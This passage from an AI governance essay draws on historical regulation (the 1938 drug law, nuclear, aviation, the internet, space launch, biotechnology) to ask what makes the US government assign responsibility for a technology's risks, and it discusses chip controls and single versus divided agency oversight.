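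A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. The deaths led lawmakers to strengthen its drug provisions and pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* describes how this turned the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated adulterated drugs into one that oversaw the evaluation of new ones. At first a drug could go on sale unless the agency objected in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. Ballentine notes that a bill was already pending then too.

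Congress acted within ten months of the first shipments. But companies had been selling medicines for well over a century by then, and the commissioner listed several other drugs that had already killed or blinded people. Congress moved quickly because of the disaster and because a bill was already waiting. The FDA also already had 239 inspectors and chemists in the field to enforce the new law.

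### Public technologies that went wrong

Aviation and medicines count against the idea that private technologies always end up with scattered regulators. The internet counts against the other half of the hypothesis, that governments assign responsibility for the risks of technologies they build, since federal agencies created it without making anyone responsible for its security. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, sees the internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology's design is easy to change, but its dangers are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the design is hard to change. A state that builds a technology is involved early enough to change the design easily, but it still has to notice the danger.

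The Atomic Energy Commission knew about the danger and had every power a risk owner needs, yet it exposed people near its Nevada test site and the Hanford works to radiation. Naming an owner settles who has to answer for a risk, but whether that owner protects the public depends on its other duties and on whether outsiders can inspect its work.

### Testing the other explanations

Nuclear weapons are the most famous case but one of the least useful for working out what shapes regulation. By 1946 the state had built the weapons and had recently destroyed two cities with them, it controlled a scarce material, and there was no private industry. Any of these facts could explain why that year's law was strict. The causes are also hard to separate for space launch, because the state built the rockets, a treaty made it liable, and the few private companies wanted a regulator.

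Comparisons within one technology are more informative because the agencies and politics stay roughly the same. Two such comparisons suggest that control points matter. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required security plans for undersea cables, which need a license to land, but withdrew the security duty it had placed on telephone companies' networks. In biology, a private laboratory must register to hold a listed pathogen but needs no federal approval to alter most other pathogens. However, Congress does not always use the control points it has. It forced TikTok's sale by threatening app stores and hosting companies, but it has never used them to set safety rules for American platforms.

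A visible disaster led Congress to pass a law on medicines, but rocket companies got a regulator before anyone had died, and the internet still had no one responsible for its security after the Morris worm and the Salt Typhoon hacks. The 1937 medicine deaths had an obvious cause and sympathetic victims, and a bill was ready to pass. An AI disaster could have the same effect if its cause were as clear. The wording of today's stalled AI bills therefore matters more than their poor prospects suggest, because Congress would probably start with whatever draft was available.

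Companies tend to ask for rules when the lack of them hurts sales, as in early aviation, or when they have to satisfy too many agencies, as with private rockets. Frontier AI companies have no trouble finding customers, and they got a light federal process. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline of the June order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model instead of 30. Conflicting state laws may still make AI companies want a single federal regulator. But the three main bills would not give them one, because they would leave stronger state laws in place.

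An agency that already has a related mandate can act quickly, as three agencies did when genetically engineered medicines and crops arrived. But if several agencies have related mandates, they divide the work. For frontier AI, the Commerce Department's testing center has the closest mandate, but it has little money and no power to demand access to a model.

Treaty liability applies only to space launch, and private space stations still lack a clear regulator despite it. No comparable treaty covers AI.

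Constitutional protection of speech is a good explanation for why social media feeds don't need a license, but not for why telephone companies have no general duty to change default passwords, which has nothing to do with speech. Vermeer warns that the government could have as much trouble restricting openly published AI models as it had with encryption software. A law that required developers to guard their models against theft, or to test whether the models help people make viruses, would be easier to defend than one about the opinions a model expresses. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows such restrictions on open models or such requirements for developers.

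Including the builder, there are seven possible causes. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, but there are only 11 cases, all from one country. Clear exceptions in both directions show that the builder is not a complete explanation. The evidence is too limited to rank the other causes with confidence, though control points and the industry's own attitude have the most support.

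### Chips and data centers as a control point

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so computing power is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that Nvidia dominates the design of these chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates their manufacture. TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because they need land, permits and enormous amounts of power. The Commerce Department already restricts exports of advanced chips, but no law requires an American company to get permission before training a model on them.

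Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, notes two limits to the comparison with uranium that even supporters of chip controls accept. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the expensive step of training. In 1937 inspectors recovered all but six of the 240 gallons of poisoned sulfanilamide by following sales slips from shop to shop, but nobody could recover a model that way after thousands of people had downloaded it.

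The control point is also likely to weaken. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China, predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up, and notes that better methods reduce the computing a model needs. Grogan's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, when American developers were forecasting costs of billions for their next models. That figure understates the cost because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, but Grogan is right that training costs are falling.

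Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and better methods cut the cost of matching that ability by two-thirds each year. After five years, a company could match it for about $410,000. Controls on chips might still work for the newest models, because the leading companies keep spending more to stay ahead, but the controls would no longer keep that ability out of reach.

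Governments can therefore control frontier AI through access to computing power, but this only delays any given danger. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about export controls, which give a country time before its competitors catch up. The delay is worth having if the government uses it to build defenses that work against everyone, such as DNA screening and safer encryption.

### The argument over nuclear comparisons

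Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have suggested an international agency for advanced AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that material does not go into weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) opposes copying the IAEA, though it credits the agency with extraordinary success except in Iraq in the 1980s and North Korea. It also counted Iran as a success so far, a judgment that looks much weaker since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA must also promote nuclear energy, and the same combination of promotion and oversight harmed the Atomic Energy Commission.

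AI Frontiers gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb.
- AI has no input as scarce and as easy to control as plutonium.
- A single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

These objections are strong against a global system for denying AI to other countries, but weaker against domestic licensing. AI Frontiers itself recommends the FDA as a better model, and a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval.

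Critics also argue that Hiroshima gave the world a shared understanding of nuclear danger, and that there is no such understanding of the dangers of AI. However, RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* says that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of atomic energy as officials now are about AI's. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that both technologies can do irreversible harm but thinks AI spreads so much faster that treaties may be too slow.

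Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being exact, and that failures can teach as much as successes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and some scholars conclude from this that rivals will refuse AI rules that lock in one country's advantage. Another study in Hatz's review cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrecy would not hold rivals back for long, and argues that developers therefore should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system. The NSA's attempt to keep AI discoveries about encryption secret may not hold rivals back for long either.

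Hatz notes that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, a difference that bears directly on the hypothesis. It is a good reason not to copy the 1946 law, but it matters less for the rules on private reactors after 1954. The works on domestic safety in Hatz's review borrow mainly from that later period and from aviation. They propose that developers prove their risks stay below a set limit, report accidents and carry insurance. These measures require inspectors whom companies can't turn away, but not a state monopoly or a scarce metal.

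Vermeer compares AI with several earlier technologies and concludes that nuclear-style controls would suit it only if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. If dangerous models become cheap, genetic engineering offers a better guide than the controls on encryption, which set national security against American business. But the pause in genetic engineering research before the Asilomar conference worked because a small group of scientists agreed on the risk. Vermeer notes that many of the people who signed a 2023 call for a pause in AI development promptly ignored it.

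Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and predicted that the government would seek more control over AI through tools such as export restrictions. The June 2026 order against Anthropic bore this out. But Leung's pattern is about keeping technology from foreign rivals, which a government can do without protecting its own public. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* drew on nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology history and proposed three goals for AI policy: preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk. Making one agency responsible for all three would repeat the mistake Congress made with the Atomic Energy Commission.

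### Whether divided responsibility is better

AI Frontiers makes a serious case for leaving AI regulation to many agencies. It argues that existing institutions already govern almost every area in which people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and should adapt their rules to it. The FDA knows more about medical software than a new AI regulator would, and the NSA knows more about hacking.

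Dividing oversight among agencies can also limit the damage when one of them fails. A company that wins over one regulator, as the large airlines apparently did in 1930, still has to deal with the others. If one agency loses its staff, as the cybersecurity agency CISA has, another may notice the danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of AI models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A single regulator that held every developer's secrets would be an especially valuable target.

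These last benefits depend on agencies having overlapping duties. Suppose that each of two agencies catches 80% of the dangerous products it examines:

| How they divide the work | Dangerous products missed |
|---|---|
| Both examine every product, and their mistakes are unrelated | 4% |
| Each examines half | 20% |
| Each examines 45%, and no one examines the rest | 28% |

Real agencies often rely on the same information from the company, so overlap would help less than it does in the table. But American practice is usually closer to the table's last row. StarLink corn got into human food even though three agencies had looked at it, and one engineered grass needed approval from none of them. If someone could use a company's unreleased AI model to learn how to make a dangerous virus, the company would not have to tell any federal agency.

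Dividing oversight by use is particularly awkward for a general-purpose model. The FDA can review a diagnostic tool built on the model, and bank regulators can check how a lender uses it, but the model itself may be dangerous before anyone has built a product on it. Several of the works Hatz reviews therefore call for one outside body with a clear mandate. Others propose that private auditors check companies' management and security while public officials test the models for the most serious dangers.

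Congress could also keep the specialized agencies and make one agency responsible for whatever they don't cover. Space launch comes close to this. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether a private rocket may fly, while the Federal Communications Commission licenses its radio. The approach works less well in orbit, where Congress has never put one agency in charge.
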